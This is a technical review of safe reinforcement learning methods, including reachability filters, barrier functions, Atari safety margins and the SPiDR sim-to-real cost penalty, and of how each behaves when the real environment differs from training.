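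Here ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the backup policy can learn from near misses. Hsu and colleagues compared it with two methods that learn collision probability from collision labels alone. Those methods marked thinner danger zones around obstacles, which left the robot less room to turn. Across five settings, the reachability filter reduced safety violations in deployment by 26% to 54% compared with earlier methods.

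Training has two stages. In "Sim", the robot practises in many randomised simulated rooms, where crashes don't matter. In "Lab", it fine-tunes its behaviour in rooms that resemble the deployment site, with the filter on throughout. Hsu and colleagues intend the Lab stage for physical test sites, but in these experiments its rooms were also simulated.

The Lab stage ends with a statistical guarantee. Hsu and colleagues train a family of policies and use a PAC-Bayes bound, which is the average performance in the Lab rooms minus a penalty. The penalty grows as fine-tuning moves the family away from where it was after the Sim stage, and shrinks as the number of rooms increases. In the simplest setting, the guaranteed success rate was 77.8% with 100 rooms and 87.6% with 1,000, while the measured rate was about 95% in both cases.

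In the physical test, the robot made three runs at each of ten indoor locations. It reached the target in 23 of the 30 runs and collided in four. The other three runs, all at the same location, were unfinished because the filter kept steering the robot away from the centre of the room. The collision-free rate of 86.7% is above the guaranteed 70.8%. SQRL, one of the two competing methods that learn from collision labels, avoided collision in 20 of 30 runs, a gap that could be due to chance in so small a test. A version with no filter or collision penalty avoided collision in 13.

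The threshold had a large effect. In realistic simulated rooms, the average success rate was 67.8% with a threshold of 5 cm, 78.6% with 10 cm and 76.2% with 15 cm. With the largest threshold, the filter could steer the robot away from one obstacle and into a tight space near a wall, and the imperfect backup policy could not get it out. At the physical location where all three runs had stalled, the robot reached its target once the researchers lowered the threshold from 10 cm to 5 cm. They suggest adapting the threshold during operation.

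One Lab setting raised the robot's minimum forward and turning speeds. After fine-tuning in 1,000 rooms, the robot collided in 11.3% of tests, compared with 4.6% at the original speeds. The robot had practised at the new speeds, so this is a test of retraining under new dynamics. When Hsu and colleagues skipped the Lab stage, the share of unsuccessful runs rose by 8% to 16% across three settings. One of the three used the same conditions as Sim, so part of the Lab stage's benefit must come from extra training rather than adaptation to a shift.

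The guarantee covers new rooms drawn from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. Hsu and colleagues state that it assumes no shift in environments between Lab and deployment. They matched the simulator to measurements of the real robot to make this assumption more plausible. They expect the guarantee to remain useful under a slight shift, but they have no bound for that case.

### Barrier functions: limiting how fast the margin shrinks

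A threshold filter does nothing until the agent reaches the boundary and then takes over completely, which, as Tonkens and colleagues note, can make the controls chatter. A barrier function makes the agent slow down as it approaches. Let h be a function of the state that is zero or positive in the region where the agent must stay. The discrete barrier condition requires every action to satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

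for some α between 0 and 1. The margin h can lose at most a fraction α of its current size in one step. With α = 0.2, a margin of 10 may shrink to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, but never below zero. At α = 1 the condition only requires that the next state be inside the region.

It is hard to find an h for which some action always satisfies the barrier condition. Distance to the ground doesn't work for the falling drone, because the drone may not have enough thrust to satisfy the condition. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the exact reachability value can serve as h. The equation V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)} implies that some action leads to a next value at least as high as the current one. That action satisfies the barrier condition for every α, as long as the current value is not negative.

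The filter must predict s′ before the agent acts, and the prediction comes from a model that may be wrong. If the model can overestimate the next h by at most e, the remedy is to subtract e from the prediction:

predicted h(s′) − e ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

With α = 0.2 and e = 1, the predicted next margin at h = 10 must be at least 9, compared with 8 without the allowance. At h = 5 it must be at least 5, so the agent may not plan to reduce its margin, and below 5 it must plan to increase it. When the model is accurate, an allowance of 1 per step therefore creates a buffer of e/α = 5.

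If the model overestimates by 1.2 per step, it exceeds the allowance by 0.2, and this excess can accumulate until h reaches −0.2/α = −1. The consequences depend on what h = 0 represents. If it represents a required 2 m gap between cars, the gap can shrink slightly without a crash. But if it marks a point of no return, like the start of the ice on the track, any overshoot leads to failure.

### Estimating model error with a Gaussian process

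*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) estimates the error allowance e from data while the agent is learning. It starts with a rough model of the dynamics and fits a Gaussian process to the difference between the model's predictions and what happens. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) at each state. The standard deviation is small near past data and large elsewhere.

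The barrier condition then uses the corrected prediction and subtracts k standard deviations from it, with k = 2 for 95% confidence. For a barrier of the form h(s) = pᵀs + q, where p gives the weight of each state variable, the condition becomes

predicted h(s′) − k |p|ᵀσ(s) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction to the agent's action that satisfies this condition. If the motors are too weak to satisfy it, the filter allows the smallest possible violation. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the violation never exceeds ε, h stays above −ε/α with high probability.

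Cheng and colleagues also trained a second network to reproduce the filter's earlier corrections and added its output to the policy's proposals, so later learning started from behaviour that was already safe. Ordinarily, the policy would keep proposing dangerous actions for the filter to correct.

The first experiment used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Cheng and colleagues combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and neither version left the safe region during training. Without the filter, both algorithms violated the limit severely. Early in training, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the allowed range, but by the end it no longer had to make corrections.

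In the second experiment, the agent controlled the fourth car in a line of five. The reward encouraged a 3 m gap, and the barrier enforced a minimum of 2 m. The agent's model left out drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and every car's acceleration was noisy. The filtered versions never broke the 2 m limit, while almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training. DDPG failed to learn a good driving policy in this task, but with the filter it still drove safely.

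These experiments show that the filter can work with a poor starting model, but they do not test a change in the dynamics after training. The pendulum's true mass and length stayed fixed, and the Gaussian process learned from the same pendulum the agent controlled.

In the standard formula, σ depends on where the past measurements lie, but not on the values measured there. It grows when the agent enters unfamiliar states, but if the pendulum later becomes heavier and keeps moving through familiar states, σ stays small while the true error grows. Cheng and colleagues refit the process on the latest 1,000 or so measurements, so μ would eventually reflect the change, but the filter would rely on a wrong bound until then.

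With k = 2, the confidence interval covers the true dynamics with about 95% probability at any single state, but the proof requires the bound to hold at every state the agent visits, which is less likely over a long episode. The method also assumes that the designer supplies a valid h. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that computing one is difficult, and that without one the agent may reach states where it can't stay safe.

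### When disturbances exceed the assumed bound

Reachability methods can plan for the worst case instead of estimating the error. An imaginary opponent picks a disturbance d from a fixed set at every step, always the one that does most harm. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews this approach, in which the discounted equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) }

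In the chain, this guarantee can disappear entirely when the wind is stronger than assumed. Suppose wind can push the robot up to one state further forward than it intended. A robot that tries to stay at A may end up at B, and one that tries to go back from B may remain there, but the robot can avoid the ice from either state. Both states have an exact worst-case value of 3. If the wind can push the robot two states, it can blow the robot from A straight onto C, and no state on the track is safe. A filter computed for the weaker wind would still assign A and B a margin of 3.

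A learned value also has its own errors. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) tested the combination with a related value, the probability of reaching a target without failing on the way. The filter switched to a backup policy when this probability was too low, and the target success rate was 99%. Training used random disturbances of up to 0.15, and the tests used maximum disturbances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Each result is an average over 11 training runs with 100 trials each, and the filtered and unfiltered policies faced identical disturbances.

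| Largest disturbance | Failures per 100 trials, no filter | Failures per 100 trials, with filter | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.15 (as in training) | 9.2 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 0.20 | 16.9 | 9.0 | 47% |

The filter still helped beyond its training range, but it prevented a smaller share of failures where failures were most common. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 successes at the highest disturbance level, so the 47% is a rough figure. The filter also missed its 99% target at the disturbance level it was trained on. The paper attributes this shortfall to a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the task policy visits. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* addresses this mismatch by collecting its training data with the filter running, so the data contain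 the same mix of task actions and overrides as deployment.

Better coverage does not help when the disturbance bound is wrong, so several methods use a bound that can change. *From Space to Time* (2025) trains a value function offline for disturbances that vary from place to place, such as wind. In simulation and real-world experiments, this approach was safer than methods whose value functions ignored the variation. But it needs an accurate disturbance bound at every state or, failing that, a conservative worst-case rate of change. Its filter is also more restrictive than necessary.

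Tonkens and colleagues recompute the value function while the robot is running, starting from the existing one to save time. A new obstacle usually affects only nearby states. But if the motors weaken or the assumed disturbance grows, the faster of their two algorithms rechecks the entire boundary of the safe region, since any state that was barely safe may now be unsafe.

In a simulation where a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove, this algorithm avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. A communication delay may have caused the one failure. Computing the value function from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. The two algorithms also adapted to new obstacles and unmodelled wind in tests on physical ground vehicles and quadcopters.

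The simulated controllers acted 50 times per second but typically received a new value function one to three times per second, so a robot could take 16 to 50 actions using an outdated one. The formal guarantee applies once the environment has stopped changing and the calculation has converged. The algorithm must also be given the new disturbance bound, since it does not infer the bound from V.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a safety filter that monitors whether the bound still fits. The filter intervenes near the edge of the safe set and also when new observations reduce confidence in the model behind that set. A quadrotor learned to fly with this filter without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When the researchers introduced a strong disturbance in flight, the quadrotor retreated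 from it safely. An agent can retreat this way only if evidence of the changed environment arrives while it can still reach safety.

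## Counting how many wrong actions an agent can afford: Atari experiments

A reachability filter needs a failure set, but an agent that has learned a video game usually has only the game's score. The score is enough for the safety margin mentioned in the first section, which counts the mistakes an agent can tolerate. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how to estimate this margin.

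The margins are meant to help human supervisors. One team could oversee several drones or self-driving trucks and attend to whichever vehicle has the smallest margin. An analyst looking for the cause of a failure could start with the low-margin steps instead of reading through thousands of others.

### From lost reward to a number of actions

Take an agent at time t, replace its next n actions with random ones, and then let it carry on as usual. The average reward this costs is what Grushin and colleagues call true criticality:

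c(t, n) = E[R | policy throughout] − E[R | n random actions, then policy]

R is the discounted sum of rewards from time t onwards. At each random step, every available action is equally likely, including the one the agent would have taken. With four available actions, an average of one random action in four therefore matches the agent's own choice and isn't a mistake.

The safety margin for a tolerance ζ is the largest n for which the loss stays within ζ for every number of random actions up to and including n. The smaller numbers have to be checked too because the loss doesn't always grow with n. If the loss is above ζ for three random actions but below ζ for four, the margin is at most 2.

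### Building the lookup table

Computing c(t, n) exactly is infeasible in any sizable game because there are too many action sequences to try. With six possible actions, there are 2.8 trillion sequences of 16. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. They save the game at time t, let the agent play on normally, and then reload the game and replay it with random actions. They do this at least ten times and stop once the average loss is known to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. Each run lasts 459 steps, since discounting makes later rewards negligible.

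This method requires a simulator that can reload a saved state, or a deterministic one that can replay an episode from the start. Collecting the data for four agents took about a week on one eight-core machine, so a deployed agent needs a substitute it can compute at every step.

The substitute, called proxy criticality, is computed from the output of the agent's own network. The experiments use two algorithms, APE-X and A3C. APE-X estimates a value for each action, and its proxy is the highest value minus the lowest. A3C gives each action a probability, and its proxy is the largest log-probability minus the smallest. Both proxies are based on the idea that a wrong action shouldn't matter much if the network rates all actions about equally.

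The log-probability version is especially crude. If the chance of the least likely action falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the proxy rises by 4.6, yet the agent behaves almost exactly as before. That is a large rise, since for the A3C agent in the shooting game Beamrider, one random action had very little effect until the proxy passed 5.

A strong preference for one action also doesn't indicate a critical moment in every kind of agent. *CARL* (2025), a study of language models that answer questions by searching, found that the agent's choices were more spread out in critical states. This need not contradict the A3C proxy, because *CARL* defines criticality as the variation in outcome when the agent samples from its own policy. An agent that always picks the same action has no such variation, even if the outcome depends heavily on that action. Grushin and colleagues considered and rejected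 definitions based on variance, since outcomes can vary widely even when a random action worsens the outcome relatively little on average.

To connect the proxy to actual losses, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes per agent and picked one time step from each. They recorded the proxy at that step and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half the steps at random and chose the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly, because high values are rare in normal play. They then discarded the 5% of records with the highest proxy values, where the data were too sparse.

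Next, a kernel density estimate turns each record into a small bell-shaped bump and adds the bumps up, which gives a smooth distribution of losses for every proxy value. From each distribution, the researchers took the 95th percentile, the loss that 95% of situations with that proxy value do not exceed. They also adjusted the resulting curve so that it never falls as the proxy rises, which can only make the margins more cautious. The curves for the six values of n form a lookup table that an agent can consult immediately.

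Suppose the 95th percentile of the loss at the agent's current proxy value is 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two and 0.7 for four. The estimated margin is then 2 if the tolerance is 0.5, and 1 if it is 0.2.

The true answer for a tolerance of 0.5 might be 3, but the table can't include 3 because nobody measured it. The table's answer is then too low, which is a cautious error. Its answer can also be too high if the loss rises and then falls again between measured values. On Pong, the APE-X agent's 95th-percentile loss was almost always lower for 32 random actions than for 16. Random actions could leave this agent "confused", so that it lost a second point after they had stopped. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

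The 95% refers to situations, and within each situation the loss is an average over many random sequences. In Pong, a lost point counts as a loss of 1. If four random actions bring a 40% chance of losing a point and change nothing else, the average loss is at most 0.4, which is within a tolerance of 0.5. A designer who wanted to keep the chance of a lost point below 5% would need a tolerance of about 0.05. The method can't resolve differences that small in these experiments, because each measured loss may be off by 0.2.

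### Results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues trained one APE-X and one A3C agent for each game. The Pong agents were almost perfect, winning by 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. The Beamrider agents scored about 7,000 points per episode, which the paper describes as intermediate.

The researchers tested the percentile curves by rebuilding them from 760 records per agent and checking them against 200 others. If the curves are right, 95% of the new losses should fall on or below them. The share that does is called the coverage. Across the 24 combinations of game, algorithm and n, coverage ranged from 93% to 100%, and it was at least 95% in 18 of them. With only 200 test cases, a shortfall of two percentage points could easily be chance.

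These figures average over all proxy values. The curve at any single value is based on far less data, equivalent to about 35 to 51 records by the paper's estimate. The paper's rough upper bound on the error at a single value is 8 to 10 percentage points, and an error that large would mean coverage of 85% to 87%.

Good coverage also doesn't show that a margin is informative. If the proxy were pure noise, the 95th percentile would still hold 95% of the time, but it would be about the same everywhere, so the margin would never change. A useful margin must shrink before something goes wrong, and Grushin and colleagues checked whether theirs did in 100 episodes of Beamrider. They left out Pong because the agents rarely lost a point.

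| Agent | Tolerance ζ | Average over all steps | 4 steps before the ship's destruction | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The A3C agent's margin was well below its average four steps before it lost the ship, while the APE-X agent's margin was normal until the last two steps, when it fell. The APE-X agent's average margin at the stricter tolerance was only 0.97, so it probably also had a margin of 0 at many harmless moments.

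Even four steps would be little use to a human supervisor, because Atari agents typically take about 15 steps a second, which makes four steps roughly a quarter of a second. The paper reports no margins from earlier than that. An automatic fallback could react in time, but Grushin and colleagues did not test one.

### How they measured the 47%

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, the lowest 5% of the A3C agent's margins in Beamrider contain 47% of its losses, so supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors.

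The measurement behind this result used the proxy. In 47% of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy value just before the ship's destruction was in the top 5% of proxy values across all episodes. Grushin and colleagues had already reported the result in terms of the proxy in their two-page 2023 paper. For APE-X, the figure was 22%, which is not in the later abstract.

A high proxy value generally means a low margin, so the two statements are close in meaning. But the table has only a few different margins (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on), and many steps share the same one, so there may be no group of steps that makes up exactly the lowest 5%.

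If the proxy were unrelated to losses, about 5% of losses would fall in its top 5% of steps. The actual share was more than nine times that for A3C and more than four times that for APE-X, but 53% of A3C losses and 78% of APE-X losses still happened outside the top 5%. To catch the losses inside it, a supervisor would have to look at about 100 steps in a 2,000-step episode.

Catching them might not help, because the proxy value in question comes from just before the ship's destruction, when it may be too late for any action to save it. No human or backup controller took over in the experiment, so the claim that catching them "could potentially prevent" losses remains a guess.

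### A large margin in a hopeless state

The definition gives misleading margins for states from which the agent will fail whatever it does. On the icy track in the previous section, the robot slides from C to the drop regardless of its actions. Random actions at C therefore do no worse than the agent's usual actions, so true criticality is zero for every n and the margin is unlimited. The exact reachability value at C is −1, which correctly indicates that failure is unavoidable.

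True criticality is also low when a way out exists but the policy doesn't take it. If an agent is about to steer its ship into an enemy, random actions can hardly make matters worse and may save it. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this. They explain that margins were low before a loss because the proxy was still high, as the network had learned that choices matter in similar-looking situations. The warnings in Beamrider therefore depended on the proxy being higher than the true criticality it is supposed to estimate.

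Measuring the loss against the best possible policy would help where a way out exists, but it would require finding that policy first, which Grushin and colleagues consider impractical. They leave a better definition to future work.

Losing reward is also different from breaking a constraint. A margin of 1 in Beamrider could mean that the ship is about to be hit, or that a wrong move would miss a valuable target. And if a task's reward doesn't register a hazard, the margin is large even right beside it. For example, a patient's glucose could fall dangerously low without affecting the margin if the reward didn't count it. The same procedure could measure added cost instead of lost reward, but the experiments did not include this.

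### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Random actions often cancel out. If each wrong steering decision moves a car 10 cm to the left or right, 16 random decisions typically leave it about 40 cm off course, compared with 160 cm if all 16 are in the same direction.

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference between random and adversarial actions in a racing simulator. After every ten actions by the driving agent, one action was either random or chosen by an adversary trained to cause crashes. The score below is the average penalty per episode for collisions and getting stuck, so values closer to zero are better.

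| Driving agent | No interference | Random actions | Adversary's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (DQN) | −0.8 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble of ten value estimates | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.5 |

Random actions added 0.2 to the ensemble's penalty, while the adversary's actions added 1.6. Pan and colleagues say this is because a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for testing agents under disturbance, likewise classes random disturbances as easy and adversarial ones as hard.

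Distribution shift can cause systematic errors even without an adversary. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) list control errors and the gap between simulation and reality among the reasons an agent's actions differ from those its policy prescribed. A worn steering motor that always undershoots, for example, makes the same error at every step, and a margin of 8 random actions doesn't show that the agent can tolerate 8 such errors. Nie and colleagues therefore train against disturbances planned over the whole episode to do the most harm.

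Grushin and colleagues used random actions because an adversary that picks the action the policy rates lowest relies on the policy's ratings, which may be wrong. The action it picks may therefore be harmless.

One way around this is to train the adversary separately by trial and error. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* for robot arms that learned by imitating demonstrations. They freeze the arm's policy and train a second network to add small disturbances that make the task fail. A state's criticality is how much predicted failure increases under the worst small disturbance this network has found.

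In a hammering task, this measure peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, just before the grasp. The gap between the best and the average action value, which is closely related to the APE-X proxy, missed that phase and peaked later, during contact. Ciftci and colleagues also retrained the policies with more weight on critical states. The average success rate over four simulated tasks was 61.5% with their measure, 46.0% with the action-value gap, and 48.5% with no weighting.

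Their measure shows where a small error would do the most damage, but not how many errors the robot can make before it fails. The measure must also be learned from failures. On a real robot arm, the adversary trained for 50 attempts at one task and 150 at another, which may be acceptable for stacking cubes but not for driving.

### When the game changes

In both Pong and Beamrider, the margins come from the same game and agent that produced the lookup table. Grushin and colleagues leave two kinds of shift to future work: transfer from a simulator to the real world, and adversarial attacks. Nobody appears to have published a later test of these margins under distribution shift.

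There are good reasons to expect these margins to be wrong under distribution shift. On a dry road, the braking car from the first section can make five late decisions and still stop before the wall. If the agent observes only speed and distance, its network receives the same inputs on a wet road, so the agent computes the same proxy and looks up the same margin. But on the wet road, the car hits the wall even if every decision is on time.

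A small change to Pong can make a winning agent lose. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the game so that the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Human players did better on this version. A DQN agent went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and an agent trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. An IMPALA agent, which used a different network, still won, but by 6 points instead of 9.

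The usual explanation is that the agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Grushin and colleagues used different agents, and Blüml and colleagues did not compute margins. But APE-X belongs to the same family as DQN, and an agent that misjudges where the ball is may also misjudge when its next move matters. Its proxy could then be low just as the ball arrives.

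Building a new table on the altered game would restore the coverage, but it could make the margins misleading in another way. Random actions can hardly lower the score of an agent that already loses almost every point, so its true criticality would fall and its margins could grow even though it now plays far worse.

Updating the table during deployment is harder still. Methods that adjust their calibration as they run, covered in a later section, compare each prediction with what happened next. Here the prediction is about what would happen if the agent acted at random, so checking it for a truck would require having the truck act at random on a public road.

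## Penalising uncertain states in simulation: a race car and a walking robot

Robots usually learn in simulators, where a crash does no damage, and then run on real hardware that behaves somewhat differently. Designers know about this sim-to-real gap in advance, but they can't measure it until the robot runs on that hardware. A uniform reduction of the budget makes the same allowance for the gap everywhere, but a simulator may predict slow driving almost perfectly and a skid very badly. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin that depends on the situation by raising the cost of states and actions for which several simulators predict different outcomes.

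### Averaging over simulated worlds

SPiDR builds on domain randomisation, the standard way to prepare a policy for the gap between simulation and reality. The policy trains in many copies of the simulator with different friction, mass or motor strength, in the hope that the real robot resembles some of them. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a 2017 object detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot in 2018, and the researchers first had to improve their model of the motors.

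When there is a cost constraint, domain randomisation limits the average cost across simulators. For example, if the braking car from earlier is on gravel, full braking might slow it at 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s² in four simulators, so from 10 m/s it needs 16.7, 12.5, 10 and 8.3 m to stop. A policy that brakes fully from 15 m away crashes only in the first simulator. If a crash has a cost of 30, the average cost is 7.5, which satisfies a budget of 10. On a real road like the first simulator, the car crashes every time and the cost is 30.

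Domain randomisation can also fail when all the simulators make the same small error. As and colleagues construct a case in which an agent chooses once between two actions, here called reckless and cautious. It then stays forever in either a state with a reward and a cost of 1 each per step, or a state with neither. Suppose the reckless action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in reality, while the cautious action leads there with probability 0.5 in every simulator and 0.6 in reality.

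With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is nine times the probability of reaching the costly state. If the budget is 5.4, the reckless action just stays within it in simulation, and training selects that action because it earns more reward. Its real cost is 6.3, which is over budget. In reality, only the cautious action is safe, with a cost of exactly 5.4. Sampling the simulators in different proportions can't fix this because they are all the same.

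### How much the real cost can exceed the simulated one

As and colleagues prove this bound:

C_real(π) ≤ E[ C_ξ(π) ] + γL/(1 − γ) · E[ D_ξ(s, a) ]

C_real(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π in the real environment. The symbol ξ stands for one simulator's physical parameters, such as friction and mass, and C_ξ(π) is the policy's cost in that simulator. The first E is an average over the simulators.

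D_ξ(s, a) is the distance between the simulator's next state and the real one after action a in state s. If the next state is random, this is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The second E averages over the simulators and over the states and actions the policy visits in them, with less weight on later steps. L is the most the policy's future cost in the real environment can change per unit of distance between two states.

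If the real next state is a distance D from the simulated one, the future cost from there differs by at most L × D. This difference starts one step later, so it is multiplied by γ. The same can happen at every step, and the discounted weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, L = 2 per metre and an error of 1 cm at every step, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 1.98.

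In the example with two actions, the bound is exact. The two final states are a distance of 1 apart and their future costs differ by 10, so L is 10. The simulators put 0.1 of the probability on the wrong state, and only at the first step. The extra cost is therefore 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is the difference between 5.4 and 6.3.

L can be very large near a point of no return. On the icy track, moving one state further forward makes a fall certain, so the bound allows a large increase in cost there even if the simulators are nearly right.

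### Replacing the unknown distance with disagreement

Based on the bound, we can add a penalty for the mismatch to the cost of each step. A penalty of γL × D is enough, because adding it up over the steps supplies the factor 1/(1 − γ). In the example, it adds 0.9 to both actions, so the reckless one fails at 6.3 and the cautious one passes at 5.4. As and colleagues use the larger factor γL/(1 − γ) per step and the largest distance over all simulators. That is also safe, but here it would leave no action within the budget. By their theorem, any policy that meets the budget with their penalty also meets it in reality.

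Nobody can calculate such a penalty before deployment, since both L and D depend on the real environment. SPiDR uses a substitute that needs only simulators:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a), where v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ)

At each training step, n simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. sᵢⱼ is component j of the prediction from simulator i, for example the car's speed. The method computes each component's variance across the simulators and sums these variances. The weight λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. Any CMDP algorithm can then train on the penalised costs, and the finished policy runs without the simulators or the penalty.

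The table gives invented predictions for the car after one second of braking from 10 m/s. The four simulators use nearly the same grip value for asphalt, but for gravel they use the different values given above. "Gentle" braking means slowing at 2 m/s², which is possible on gravel in all four simulators.

| Action | Predicted speeds (m/s) | Predicted distances (m) | v | Penalty with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
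| Full braking, asphalt | 5.1, 5.0, 5.0, 4.9 | 7.55, 7.50, 7.50, 7.45 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Full braking, gravel | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 8.5, 8.0, 7.5, 7.0 | 1.56 | 3.13 |
| Gentle braking, gravel | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 |

On asphalt, the car can start braking fully a little over 10 m from the wall with almost no penalty. To avoid the penalty on gravel, it must brake gently, which takes 25 m. If the real gravel allows braking at 5 m/s², full braking would have stopped the car in 10 m, so it has 15 m in reserve. The car therefore keeps a wide buffer on gravel and a narrow one on asphalt, even though the penalty has no term for the wall.

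Variance is only a rough measure of the distance between predictions. Halving their spread halves the distances but cuts v to a quarter, so small disagreements add very little to the penalty. The sum also depends on units, so measuring speed in km/h instead of m/s would make its variance count 13 times as much.

### Trials on the car and the Go1

The real race car was a remote-controlled model that had to reach a target without hitting any of three obstacles. The cost of touching an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions incurred higher costs, and each time step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The second robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, followed commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for every time step with a joint in the outermost quarter of its range, where the robot's legs can collide and make it fall.

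As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation with five random seeds, then ran each policy five times on the real car or ten times on the real Go1. On both robots, SPiDR met the constraint in simulation and in reality, while domain randomisation met it in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality. Training the car without the penalty but with a budget of 7.5, or even 0, lowered its real-world cost, but the cost still exceeded the limit.

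SPiDR's caution did not reduce reward much. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose policies often drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot. Switching the learning algorithm from SAC to PPO did not change the safety result on the Go1.

Choosing λ involves trials on the real robot, which complicates the claim that SPiDR needs no real data. To set λ, As and colleagues recommend measuring the typical size of v in simulation and picking candidate values that make the penalty about as large as the highest cost per step. The designer then runs the robot with the largest candidate and lowers λ until the real cost is close to the budget. The team chose λ this way for its own robots.

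As and colleagues reply that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that later trials only improve performance. That is reasonable, but before the first run nobody has checked whether λ is large enough. They suggest relying on prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is.

### RAMU and the limits of altered data

The Go1 comparison also included RAMU, a method from *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023). With its default settings, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall.

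RAMU trains in one environment and alters the recorded data. If the agent moved from s to s′, the altered next state is

s̃ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

with a separate random x between −0.2 and 0.2 for each component of the state. RAMU generates five such states, estimates the future cost from each, and gives the worse ones more weight. With the default risk measure, the worst of the five gets about 46% of the weight and the best under 6%.

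Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks with altered physics. Policies trained with it met the constraint in 80% of cases, compared with 51% for the same algorithm without it. Domain randomisation reached 76% when it varied the parameter that changed in the test, but only 55% when it varied a different one. This dependence on varying the right parameter is a serious weakness in a method meant to prepare for unknown changes.

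RAMU guarantees robustness to other weightings of the altered outcomes, so the guarantee depends on the chosen alterations and risk measure. It does not cover outcomes that the alterations never produce. The formula only stretches or shrinks the observed change, so a component that did not change stays the same in every altered version. The guarantee therefore does not cover a sideways push on a robot that was moving straight ahead.

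The poor result on the Go1 is weak evidence against weighting bad outcomes more heavily. As and colleagues think that RAMU failed mainly because it trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation. RAMU could be combined with domain randomisation, but they did not try this.

### Six transfers between simulators

As and colleagues also measured transfer from one simulated environment to another, where the "real" physics can be inspected. Four tasks came from the RWRL benchmark: swinging up a pole on a cart, and controlling a walker, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. The other two were a navigation task with hazards and a simulated version of the race car. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on all six.

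In five of the tasks, the test changed a physical parameter that training had held fixed, such as the length of the walker's torso. The race car was harder because its training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within budget on this task. Domain randomisation failed even after the researchers widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. On the RWRL tasks, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR.

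The researchers varied n, the number of simulators used to compute each penalty, from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks. The cost stayed within budget on all three when n was 8 or more. Up to n = 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation, because the predictions run in parallel on a graphics processor.

### When the simulators share an error

The safety theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the true mismatch, but v measures how much the simulators differ from one another. If every simulator assumes a dry road, they can all predict the same wrong stopping distance, making both the disagreement and the penalty zero.

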